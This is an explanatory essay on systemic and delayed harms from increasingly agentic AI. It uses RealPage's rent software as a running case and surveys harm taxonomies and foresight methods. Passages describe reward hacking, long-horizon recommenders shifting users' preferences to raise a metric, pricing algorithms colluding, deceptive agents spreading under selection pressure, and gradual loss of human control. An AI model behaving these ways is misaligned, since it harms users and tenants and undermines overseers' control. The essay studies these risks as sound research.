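# Anticipating systemic and delayed harms from increasingly agentic AI systems

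## What are systemic and delayed harms, and why might more agentic AI cause more of them?

Systemic harms from AI build up from many small decisions, and delayed harms surface long after the decision that caused them. Researchers have grown more worried about both as companies build AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little instruction on how to do it and little human intervention. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the worry with software that recommends apartment rents. Each recommendation looks minor, but together they may have raised rents across the United States.

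### What economists and courts have found about the rent software

The software belongs to RealPage, a Texas company that sells management tools to landlords. The software estimates how much demand for an apartment changes with its price, and suggests a rent. According to the Justice Department, it relied on nonpublic data that competing landlords shared. After ProPublica investigated the product in 2022, dozens of tenants sued.

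Users of the software might charge higher rents because it suppresses competition or because it helps managers react faster to the market. If it helps them react faster, they should charge less than their neighbours in a slump and more in a boom. If it suppresses competition, by steering users towards the rents that a single owner of all their buildings would choose, they should charge more at any time. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) found signs of both effects in rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 across 50 metropolitan areas. During the recession of 2008–2010, users cut rents and filled more apartments than non-users did. But in a model of how renters choose between apartments, joint profit-seeking among users of the same software fitted the data better than ordinary competition did. The paper estimates the resulting markup at an average of $25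 a month across 4.2 million apartments.

That is $300 a year for a tenant, which is easy to miss on one lease. Other estimates differ a good deal. The White House Council of Economic Advisers also tried to isolate the effect of coordination in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024). It estimated $70 a month per apartment and more than $3.8 billion for 2023 alone, according to *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by the housing advocacy group NLIHC. In a PYMNTS article, Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol give a reason to expect a small effect: apartment buildings run nearly full, so a landlord has little room to take in a rival's tenants, leaving little competition for coordination to remove.

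How to interpret the evidence is still unsettled. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* that pooled information can change prices without collusion, and they are now trying to separate the two effects. RealPage maintains that its use of data has lowered rents.

The litigation has changed how RealPage's software works but has not established whether the old version broke the law. In May 2026 a federal judge approved a settlement between the government and RealPage (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). According to the Justice Department, RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic data to set live prices, may train its models on such data only once it is at least 12 months old, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The company admitted no wrongdoing, WSOC-TV reported, and the Justice Department's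 *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) records that the two sides agreed without a trial.

A court has approved nearly $360 million for renters in a separate class action, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. But the defendants deny the allegations, and the court "has not decided who is right or wrong," according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

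A court may still rule. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026) reports that a suit by several states survived RealPage's attempt to have it dismissed. A ruling will not come soon in the District of Columbia, where a judge has cancelled a jury trial set for March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

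This software was not very agentic. It proposed rents, which managers could accept or review. Calder-Wang and Kim note that managers reportedly accepted 80 to 90% of the time, but they could always refuse. If the economists are right about coordination, the harm occurred even though the software had little agency, so systemic harms don't require much of it. Whether more agency would make such harms worse needs a separate argument.

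### Two definitions and four characteristics

Chan and colleagues define a systemic harm as one "pervasively embedded in society" and a delayed harm as one "whose cause has a non-immediate impact". A harm can be one without the other. A rent rise across a whole city is systemic even if it starts within weeks, and a scoring error that costs one person a pension decades later is delayed but not systemic. The paper focuses on harms that are both, which affect groups of people after some time. Low-stakes decisions can produce these harms, which Chan and colleagues expect to be long-lasting and hard to fix.

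Agency, in their usage, is a matter of degree and has nothing to do with consciousness. Four characteristics raise it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal without concrete instructions on how.
- Directness of impact is the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
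- Long-term planning is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions far ahead.

The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, a researcher types the queries, opens the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic, then searches and compiles the review itself. WebGPT, a language model that OpenAI built to browse the web, could already do some of this. Such a system saves the researcher from having to decide which papers are relevant, but also takes that decision away. One poor review does little damage, but if thousands of researchers relied on a system that kept passing over the same journals, a whole field could narrow without anyone having decided that it should.

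A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator, but it follows a fixed routine and affects only the product in front of it, so the authors consider it autonomous but not agentic.

### How each characteristic could spread or delay harm

The paper does not trace a separate route from each characteristic to systemic or delayed harm, but the routes are fairly easy to reconstruct.

Underspecification means that an operator names the goal but not the method, so the system may find a method that nobody forbade because nobody imagined it. The rent software is a small example. A landlord who raises the rent alone loses tenants to the building next door. If all the landlords raise rents together, tenants have fewer places to go, so demand responds less to price and the most profitable rent is higher. Calder-Wang and Kim, who had no access to the code, could not tell whether the software calculated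 rents using tenants' response to one landlord's increase or to a joint increase. A landlord who asks for the best price doesn't specify this either, but tenants, who never use the software, pay more if it assumes a joint increase.

Greater directness of impact removes both the person who might have hesitated before acting and a limit on volume, since a manager can review only so many rents in a day. A system that posted rents by itself could repeat a small error on many leases before anyone compared them, and the first sign of trouble might be a pattern in the statistics a year later.

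A goal-directed system that pursues a measurable objective pushes in the same direction with every decision. Each decision can do a little damage to anything the objective leaves out, such as the interests of people who are not customers, and that damage adds up. Careless mistakes tend to vary in direction, so many of them cancel out over millions of decisions.

Long-term planning probably contributes most to delayed harm, because a system that plans can accept a worse result now for a better one later. Each step may look harmless, and the purpose is visible only in the whole sequence. Chan and colleagues argue that, for systems that govern, analyzing one decision will not explain the plan behind it.

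Their best-developed case is the recommender system, the software that chooses what a social media user sees next. Some companies train theirs by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a score over time. Suppose that on any given night a user has a 50% chance of watching a gardening video if shown one, and a 40% chance of watching an angry political clip. A recommender that maximises tonight's viewing will choose the gardening video. But suppose also that a week of angry clips would change the user's tastes, raising the chance of watching one to 70%. Over 30 nights, recommending gardening videos would yield 15 views on average, and recommending angry clips about 19. A recommender that maximises the month's viewing will therefore choose the angry clips, changing the user's tastes in the process.

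The general result, taken from earlier papers, is that a system with a long horizon has an incentive to alter people's preferences, beliefs or psychology if doing so raises the metric. "Incentive" here means only that the change would improve the metric. Nobody has to intend the change, and the system need not represent it as manipulation.

Recommenders in use may not behave this way. In 2023 Chan and colleagues described measuring and addressing the effect in real products as an open problem. They acknowledged that the evidence on whether social media contributes to polarisation and poor mental health is mixed, and that many of the alleged harms don't involve a long-horizon algorithm. They could, however, document exposure, as YouTube, Meta and Spotify had already put recommenders based on reinforcement learning into live products, and Facebook alone had almost three billion users.

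The paper describes two other classes of harm. One is collective disempowerment, in which people lose the ability to govern themselves together, either because they hand decisions to AI systems bit by bit (later writers call a broader version of this "gradual disempowerment") or because power becomes concentrated among the few who control those systems. The other is harms yet to be identified, which could come from behaviour that nobody designed. An example of such behaviour is reward hacking, where a system earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded.

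### The case for anticipating these harms early

Auditors usually examine a system after its deployment. By the time they can detect a delayed harm, its cause has been at work for some time. Chan and colleagues therefore wanted researchers to study increasingly agentic systems before their wide release, through small experiments, simulations, scenario planning and forecasting. They argued that this was urgent because such systems were coming whether or not anyone had prepared for them.

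The plainest motive for building more agentic systems is money. By definition, they need less human labour, and they may also find better solutions because they can search among methods that people would not have considered. For example, AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a match where it played a winning move that had looked like a mistake. Armed forces have a similar motive, since an army that waits for human decisions may fear losing to one that does not. If one military adopts more agentic systems, it could push others to follow in an unsafe race.

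Prestige matters too. "Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said "the prospect of discovery is too sweet" even though he believed political systems would use AI to terrorise people. The paper also judges that the EU and UK regulatory plans of the time did not cover the development of agentic systems.

Their last, technical reason is that agency can emerge without anyone planning it. Language models learn to predict text, yet researchers found that adding "let's think step-by-step" to a prompt greatly improved their sequential reasoning, which long tasks require. If that is right, deciding not to build agents would offer developers limited protection, because work on general ability could produce some agency anyway.

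Chan and colleagues anticipated several objections, including that progress might be slow. They accepted that AI researchers have a history of overoptimism, that models in 2023 planned badly, and that deployed systems often failed to do what their makers advertised. But they replied that models were improving predictably with size, data and computing power, so systems "appreciably more agentic" than the existing ones seemed likely even without a breakthrough. They also thought failures would do little to stop deployment, given the hype and investment behind it.

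The 2023 prediction that more agentic AI systems would be deployed has turned out to be right. The examples given then were early products such as AutoGPT, a program that chained together calls to GPT-4, and by late 2026 AI agents are in wide use. This supports the premise of the argument but doesn't show whether the predicted harms followed.

A second objection was that this work encourages technological determinism, because talking about future AI systems makes them sound inevitable and so excuses the people who build them. The paper replied that people can campaign to ban a use of AI while also working to limit the damage in case the campaign fails. This is reasonable, but the paper conceded that such work can itself add to the sense of inevitability, and its remedy, thoughtful framing, is modest.

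Critics might also say that calling software an agent shifts blame from people to machines. The authors reply that agency and responsibility are separate, and that the law already holds employers liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They add that people who think AI cannot have agency will not notice when they are giving up their own. The rent litigation fits this view, since the plaintiffs sued RealPage and the landlords who used its software. But it also shows that the principle settles little in practice, since money changed hands and the defendants still deny wrongdoing.

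### Why such harms escape notice

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) offer an explanation for why these harms attract so little attention even though they may be large. They argue that people underestimate harms that depend on a history of use because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. They call this trajectory neglect and trace it to salience, attribution and measurement. They object to inferring that a system is safe for sustained use because nobody found a bad answer in a sample, but they do not claim that long use of AI is harmful in general. Theirs is a position paper, mostly about chatbots.

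A harm's salience depends on whether it leaves something a reviewer can inspect, as a dangerous answer does. A user's slow loss of confidence, or of willingness to consider other views, leaves no such record. A reply that supports an upset user may look proper to an outsider, even when it is the fortieth in a row to confirm the same grievance.

Harms are hard to attribute because people already have their own troubles and habits. If someone grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be a cause, a response to the isolation, or both. Li and colleagues cite a four-week trial of chatbot use that found no significant effect from the kinds of use it assigned at random. Participants who used the chatbot more fared worse, but they chose how much to use it, so the trial could not show that the extra use was the cause. Economists studying rents faced the same difficulty, because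 quick reaction and coordination look alike in a boom.

Measurement is the most practical obstacle. A test of outputs has a clear target and a repeatable scoring procedure, but researchers studying change over time have to decide which outcome counts as harm, how long to wait for it, and what to compare it with. Averages can also mislead, because the same pattern of use may help one person and hurt another. Researchers who look for a harmed subgroup will sometimes find an apparent one by chance, unless they have designed the study carefully.

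## Which harms have been catalogued, and what do the lists miss?

Researchers have to identify a slow harm before they can measure it. Since 2022, several groups have drawn up taxonomies, or organized lists, of harms that developers, auditors and regulators can use as a checklist or a shared vocabulary. The lists differ mainly in whether they sort harms by who gets hurt, which part of society is under threat, how AI systems interact, or how people lose influence over time.

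### Harms to people and groups

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, largely from computing research, and sorted the harms they found into five types:

- Representational harms occur when a system reproduces demeaning beliefs about a social group, for example by showing more adverts that mention arrests when someone searches for a Black-sounding name.
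- Allocative harms occur when a system withholds money, housing, work or other resources from people who already have less.
- Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works worse for some groups, such as speech recognition that misunderstands certain speakers.
- Interpersonal harms occur when technology damages relations between people, as online stalking does.
- Social system harms occur when algorithms widen inequality or destabilise a society.

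A product team can use most of this list before release, because the team can check whether its software fails a particular group. Only one of the five headings covers systemic harms. The search also favoured familiar harms, since its terms included "allocative harm" and "representational harm", which the machine learning literature already used.

### Threats to whole societies

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) covers only large-scale risks. It draws 13 categories of risk from 86 documents, selected from 1,781 screened: control, democracy, discrimination, economy, environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, power, security, and warfare. It also lists 50 sources of these risks, such as unclear responsibility and the cumulative effects of AI use.

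They took their definition of systemic risk from the EU AI Act. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it and their customers.

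Chan and colleagues' 2023 paper calls a harm systemic if it is embedded throughout society, whereas the EU definition depends on how large the risk is and what kind of model it comes from. The Act's examples include major accidents, help with chemical weapons and interference with critical infrastructure, some of which could happen within hours. A rent rise across millions of apartments is systemic in Chan and colleagues' sense but probably not in the EU's, because software that only sets rents is not a general-purpose model. In finance, as Uuk and colleagues point out, "systemic risk" usually means the possible collapse of a whole financial system.

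Although the EU definition doesn't require a risk to be slow, Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks from AI tend to be cumulative and rarely have a single source. They based this on academic papers, and their search terms shaped the result. They looked for papers that paired "artificial intelligence" or a similar term with phrases like "existential risk" and "societal impact", so they would have missed an economist's study of a pricing algorithm's effects if it didn't use such phrases.

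### Harms from interaction between AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers only harms that depend on several AI systems acting together, and describes three ways such a group can fail.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal and still get in each other's way. Two self-driving cars may both try to let an ambulance through, but if one follows the American convention and pulls right while the other follows the Indian one and pulls left, they can block the road.

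In conflict, the agents' goals differ, and they reach an outcome that leaves someone worse off than necessary without benefiting anyone else. This includes war and much smaller matters. For example, an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. If many assistants did this, restaurants would be fully booked even though many of their tables would go unused.

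Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. According to research that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, and by 9% across all markets with competition. An algorithm may learn by trial and error that high prices are profitable, without anyone telling it to collude. Hammond and colleagues think this is probably what happened in Germany.

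The report also identifies seven risk factors that make such failures more likely: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, commitment and trust problems, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has) and security weaknesses. Three of them are most relevant to slow or system-wide harm.

Errors can spread from one AI system to another. In a small test, AI models rewrote news articles eight times, and the share of factual questions that a model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60%. Many agents also run on the same few underlying models, so separate systems are likely to act, and make mistakes, in the same way at the same time. A company that tests only its own product won't see that its competitors' products have the same flaw.

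Selection pressures act more slowly. Developers and users keep the agents that do well and drop the rest. If doing well means beating other agents, aggressive or deceptive ones could become common even though no one set out to build them.

Destabilising dynamics are usually fast. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million. That did no harm, but in the "flash crash" of May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies found that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

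Hammond and colleagues leave out harms that a single system could cause in much the same way, so their list omits Chan and colleagues' example of a recommender that gradually changes a user's tastes. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov also study interaction in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025), but they separate sudden systemic risks, such as a blackout in an AI-run power grid, from slow erosion. Their example of erosion is social media, which they say steadily increases polarisation. If Chan and colleagues were right to call the evidence for this mixed, that claim is too confident.

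### Slow loss of human influence

Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. People who write about them have usually imagined a sudden event, such as a superintelligent AI system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock, perhaps a modest one, causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor. If she is right, the everyday harms in Shelby and colleagues' list could also contribute to a catastrophe.

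Kasirzadeh's main scenario is set in 2040. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, hijacked household devices are attacking power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The scenario shows how such problems could compound, but it doesn't help anyone judge how close a real society is to collapse. She leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work, and the time axis on her graph has no units.

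Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a decline that needs no final shock. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well at present. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but these systems also need people in order to function. In the United States about 60% of GDP pays for labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so businesses mostly make what people want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.
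2. AI weakens that need. If it does most of the work, less money goes to workers and they have less to spend. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as governments that live on oil revenue do now.
3. Competition drives the change. A company or country that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, so the shift can go ahead even if hardly anyone wants the result.
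4. Changes in one area feed changes in the others. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes further automation easier.
5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. In the milder version they are comfortable but have little say. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs.

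Harmful ideologies have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that held them, but AI systems could keep spreading an ideology no matter how much it harmed people.

People as a whole could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think that making individual systems follow instructions is not enough.

The second step of the argument is the weakest. Institutions that no longer need people might still serve them out of habit, because the law requires it, or because voters insist. The comparison with oil states is suggestive, but those states still rely on human soldiers and officials. The argument is about societies that do without human labour, and none has existed yet.

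Two papers suggest more specific mechanisms. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) starts with individual users. An increasing amount of important work could drift away from human values if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, even when the teams' work conflicts with the values people would otherwise express. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) starts with institutions, which may remove human deliberation because they come to see it as slow and expensive.

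### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. In his reading, all the feedback in their scenarios makes things worse, the public mostly looks on, and AI spreads fairly uniformly around the world.

Jedlička notes that workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers did the same in the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers demanded rules on AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. People also act on what they expect. Customers who fear that a bank will fail, for example, can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. Fear of powerful AI could therefore change its development before the technology arrives, a break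 that he calls a "social singularity". He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to diverge, because their institutions differ so much.

His examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He accepts that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to stop AI. He also accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before sudden unrest or revolution interrupts them.

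The best available reply to the critique is in Kulveit and colleagues' own earlier paper. They consider whether the state, the market and culture could keep one another in check, and argue that such remedies can backfire. For example, redistribution could replace lost wages, but it would leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them. They also expect AI to take over much police and military work. Protest has often worked partly because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated forces might not refuse.

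The disagreement seems to depend largely on timing. A strike is powerful while employers need the strikers, so early resistance could change the outcome as Jedlička expects. If people wait until AI has replaced most workers and soldiers, Kulveit and colleagues' reply is much stronger. It also matters whether a country that adopts AI slowly can compete with faster ones, and neither paper settles this.

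### The rent software in each list

The software that may have raised rents across American cities fits somewhere in all of these schemes, but never completely.

| List | Where the rent case fits | What this brings out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | Economic loss, a form of allocative harm | Tenants lose money, and poorer tenants can least afford it | Why rents rose. Their pricing example is about charging some people more than others, but here all tenants in a city may pay more |
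| Uuk and colleagues | Economy, though probably outside the EU definition | A small markup matters when millions of homes are involved | The mechanism, and who gains |
| Hammond and colleagues | Collusion | Competing landlords may stop undercutting one another | Who bears the cost, and the possibility that the software just reacts faster to the market |
| Kasirzadeh | One economic strain among many | Dearer housing could add to other pressures on society | Whether this particular strain makes much difference |
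| Kulveit and colleagues | A small transfer of decisions from managers to software | Managers reportedly accepted most recommendations | The extra profit went to landlords, so some people lost out to others |

Hammond and colleagues' list comes closest to explaining the case, but it classifies the case as collusion, and economists and lawyers are still arguing about whether it is.

### What a list can and cannot do

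Lists of harms help people find risks they would otherwise miss. A team building pricing software might think of unfair discounts but not collusion until it reads Hammond and colleagues. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that opened in 2024 with 777 risks from 43 earlier frameworks, now has seven broad domains and 24 subdomains. It also sorts risks by whether a person or an AI system causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the harm arises before or after deployment. But "after deployment" covers everything from the first minute to the thirtieth year, so even these categories give little information about how long a harm takes to appear.

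A checklist can also narrow the search for harms. Shelby and colleagues warn that theirs could draw attention away from harms it doesn't include. Agreement among several lists doesn't mean much either, because their authors overlap. Kasirzadeh helped write both Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy and Hammond and colleagues' report, and Chan and Kulveit also helped write the report.

Readers can't tell from a list how likely a harm is. Uuk and colleagues listed their categories alphabetically and deliberately did not judge whether any of the risks was plausible. A list also can't establish what the harms will lead to. Jedlička starts from much the same items as Kulveit and colleagues, including job losses, powerful AI companies and governments that want more control. Kulveit and colleagues expect these to reinforce one another until people lose their influence, while Jedlička thinks they could just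 as well provoke a revolt.

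## Which methods are used to foresee these harms, and how well do they work?

Researchers use structured foresight methods to judge how a listed harm might arise and how likely it is. Four common methods are writing scenarios, tracing hazards through a system, polling experts, and simulating people with language models. Researchers have rarely compared the results with what happened later, partly because many of the predicted dates are still to come.

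### Scenarios

Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked 156 EU residents to write scenarios, which are short stories about a possible future, describing how generative AI might harm the news within five years. A third were ordinary news consumers, a third worked in writing or marketing, and a third worked in information technology.

Each participant read a briefing on what the technology could do, where it failed and how it was developing. They then wrote a story of about 300 words, with a setting, characters and a plot, and suggested how to prevent the harm it described. The researchers discarded 20 stories as off-topic and 17 that participants seemed to have rushed or written with AI. They sorted the harms in the remaining 119 into ten themes, including labour, media quality, politics and social cohesion.

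The stories often connected these themes. In some, publishers under financial pressure print AI-written articles without checking them, and the errors spread until readers no longer know what to believe. Scenarios are well suited to systemic harm because someone writing a story has to explain how job losses lead to polarisation, while a list would put the two under separate headings. The three groups also noticed different things. For example, news consumers wrote the most about well-being, while it was mainly the technology workers who mentioned hacking.

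How often a harm appears in the stories is weak evidence of how likely it is. Kieslich and colleagues asked the writers for negative impacts, after a briefing that mentioned inaccuracy and bias. They aimed for plausible stories rather than predictions, and since the stories are set in about 2028, nobody can check them yet.

Other researchers rarely check whether their scenarios come true either. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed a decade of papers in a large computing library and found 59 that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. Only ten of these were mainly about anticipating threats and risks. The review recorded who wrote the scenarios, who judged them and what form they took, but not whether any came true. Use of the method grew from about two papers a year between 2015 and 2020 to 15 in 2024, but this growth does not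 show that the scenarios are accurate.

The best argument for scenarios is that they can reveal harms that aren't on any list. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, point out that assessments built on predefined checklists leave little room for harms that emerge only once people use a product. They showed members of the public scenarios about ten harms and collected 228 distinct proposals for who should do what. They had GPT-4 write the scenarios because stories by people tend to mix several harms together. Separating the harms made the survey easier to run but removed the connections between them that make human stories useful.

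### Tools that prompt developers

Few developers have time to run a scenario study, so some researchers have built reminders to consider harms into the software that developers already use. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that reads the instructions a developer is writing for a language model. It shows the developer news reports about similar products, drawn from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the product, who else it might affect and how it might harm them.

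Forty-two people at Google took part in a test of Farsight, a tool that helps people identify the possible harms of AI products. They first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then examined a different product using either Farsight, a lighter version of it, or a written guide that included Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. On average, Farsight users named 2.4 more harms than they had at the start, and users of the lighter version named 3.0 more. People who had used the guide showed no improvement.

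People can name more harms without foreseeing them correctly. Seven raters scored the harms for likelihood and severity, and the average scores did not change after people used the tool. The raters also barely agreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If people with experience in responsible AI can't agree on which harms of a summariser are likely, their ratings are a poor substitute for evidence of what happened.

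*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that relies even more heavily on the past. It compares a new product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents and picks out the most relevant ones. GPT-4o rated its choices above those of a simpler text-matching method in 86% of comparisons, but the tool was trained on GPT-4o's ratings. A researcher who judged 50 of the pairs agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. In a separate study, 21 people rated their own risk plans more highly after using the tool, but there was no comparison group, so the improvement could have come from spending more time on the plans.

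Tools built on past incidents are biased towards harms that someone has already reported, and slow harms often produce no incident to report. Economists found signs of rent coordination in data that end in 2019, but the press investigation came only in 2022. A developer who searched for incidents involving rent software in 2015 would probably have found nothing worrying.

### Hazard analysis

Engineers use hazard analysis to find dangers in aircraft and nuclear plants before anyone gets hurt. One version, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure of control. This can happen even when every part works as intended, as it might when landlords each follow sensible-looking advice and rents rise across a city. Applied to the rent software, its four steps would go roughly like this:

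1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is damage to something that people value, and a hazard is a state of the system that could lead to it. Here the loss is that tenants pay more than they would if landlords competed. The hazard is that competing landlords follow rents calculated from one another's private data. The analyst also draws a boundary around the parts of the system that someone can control.
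2. **Map the control structure.** The analyst draws who controls what and what information comes back. RealPage controls the software, which recommends rents to managers, who set them. Managers learn how many apartments they have filled and at what price. Nobody in this loop has the job of watching what happens to rents across the city.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** An action can be unsafe because someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or too short a time. The software might recommend a rent that is profitable only if competitors raise theirs too, and a manager might fail to reject it.
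4. **Work out the loss scenarios.** The analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen. A manager might accept a high rent because the building's income is rising, which looks like success. This suggests a safeguard, such as monitoring rents across all users or keeping competitors' current data out of the calculation. RealPage has since had to accept a restriction of the second kind.

The exercise is much easier with hindsight. An analyst hired by one landlord would probably have drawn the boundary around that landlord's buildings and missed the hazard. The hazard shows up only if the boundary includes competitors, whom no single landlord controls.

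*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, a program that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The lead author carried out the analyses, using published work and conversations with people who knew the systems. STPA's four steps worked, but they needed some changes.

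The storyboard analysis had to cover losses beyond injury and damage, such as loss of creativity and diversity. The analyst also had to allow for AI systems whose role changes. A sepsis alert is advice if doctors may ignore it, but it effectively controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. Retraining, updates and new uses can also make old safeguards inadequate after a system's release. Traditional STPA doesn't usually consider this because it assumes that a system's abilities are fixed. Of these changes to the method, the last matters most for delayed harm because it gives analysts a reason to repeat the analysis after release.

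STPA can find dangers that a test of the model would miss. For example, a sepsis model might pass an accuracy test and still contribute to a death if a doctor misunderstands its alerts. But Rismani and colleagues compared the hazards they found with earlier research and expert opinion, not with later accidents, so their study can't show how many real harms the method would catch. They also acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's choices and that none of their cases involved an agentic system.

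STPA is also less developed for the systems most likely to cause systemic harm. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study how people might lose control of AI, but considers only a simple arrangement of controller and controlled process. The paper leaves systems with several AI agents, or with no single controller, for later work. A housing market in which many landlords use the same software is an example of a system with no single controller.

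### Expert judgement

Some researchers ask experts how likely a harm is, because neither scenarios nor STPA estimates this. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds. After each round, they see one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The survey covered 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, and each expert rated only those in their own field. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm included, for example, more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion, or the global collapse of democracy.

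On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody adds protections specific to AI. Dangerous AI capabilities got the highest estimate, 21.5%. Five risks stayed above 10% even when the experts assumed that companies and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Three of those five are mostly slow or diffuse: concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm.

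Saeri and colleagues warn that these percentages describe what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance do happen. Nobody can check this for the Delphi study until its five-year forecast period ends. The participants were also specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, so they may worry about it more than other experts do.

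The severity scale is also a problem for slow harms. Saeri and colleagues say that experts may find it easier to picture a security disaster than a gradual social or economic change. The scale also fits accumulating losses badly. At the annual rate the White House estimated for 2023, five years of rent coordination would cost tenants about $19 billion. That falls in a gap between "severe" losses, which end at $10 billion, and "catastrophic" ones, which start at $100 billion. People's overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most, possibly because the scale doesn't capture everything they were worried about.

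A 2022 forecasting tournament offers some evidence of how accurate such judgements are. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks, including whether AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes of those four questions a 9.7% chance, and domain experts 24.6%.

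The same participants were too optimistic about green technology, so expecting everything to happen faster would not have fixed the forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. That is mildly encouraging for foreseeing delayed harms, since things such as rents and trust in the news usually change slowly too. But extending a trend works only if someone is already measuring the right thing, and it can't show how much of the change is due to AI.

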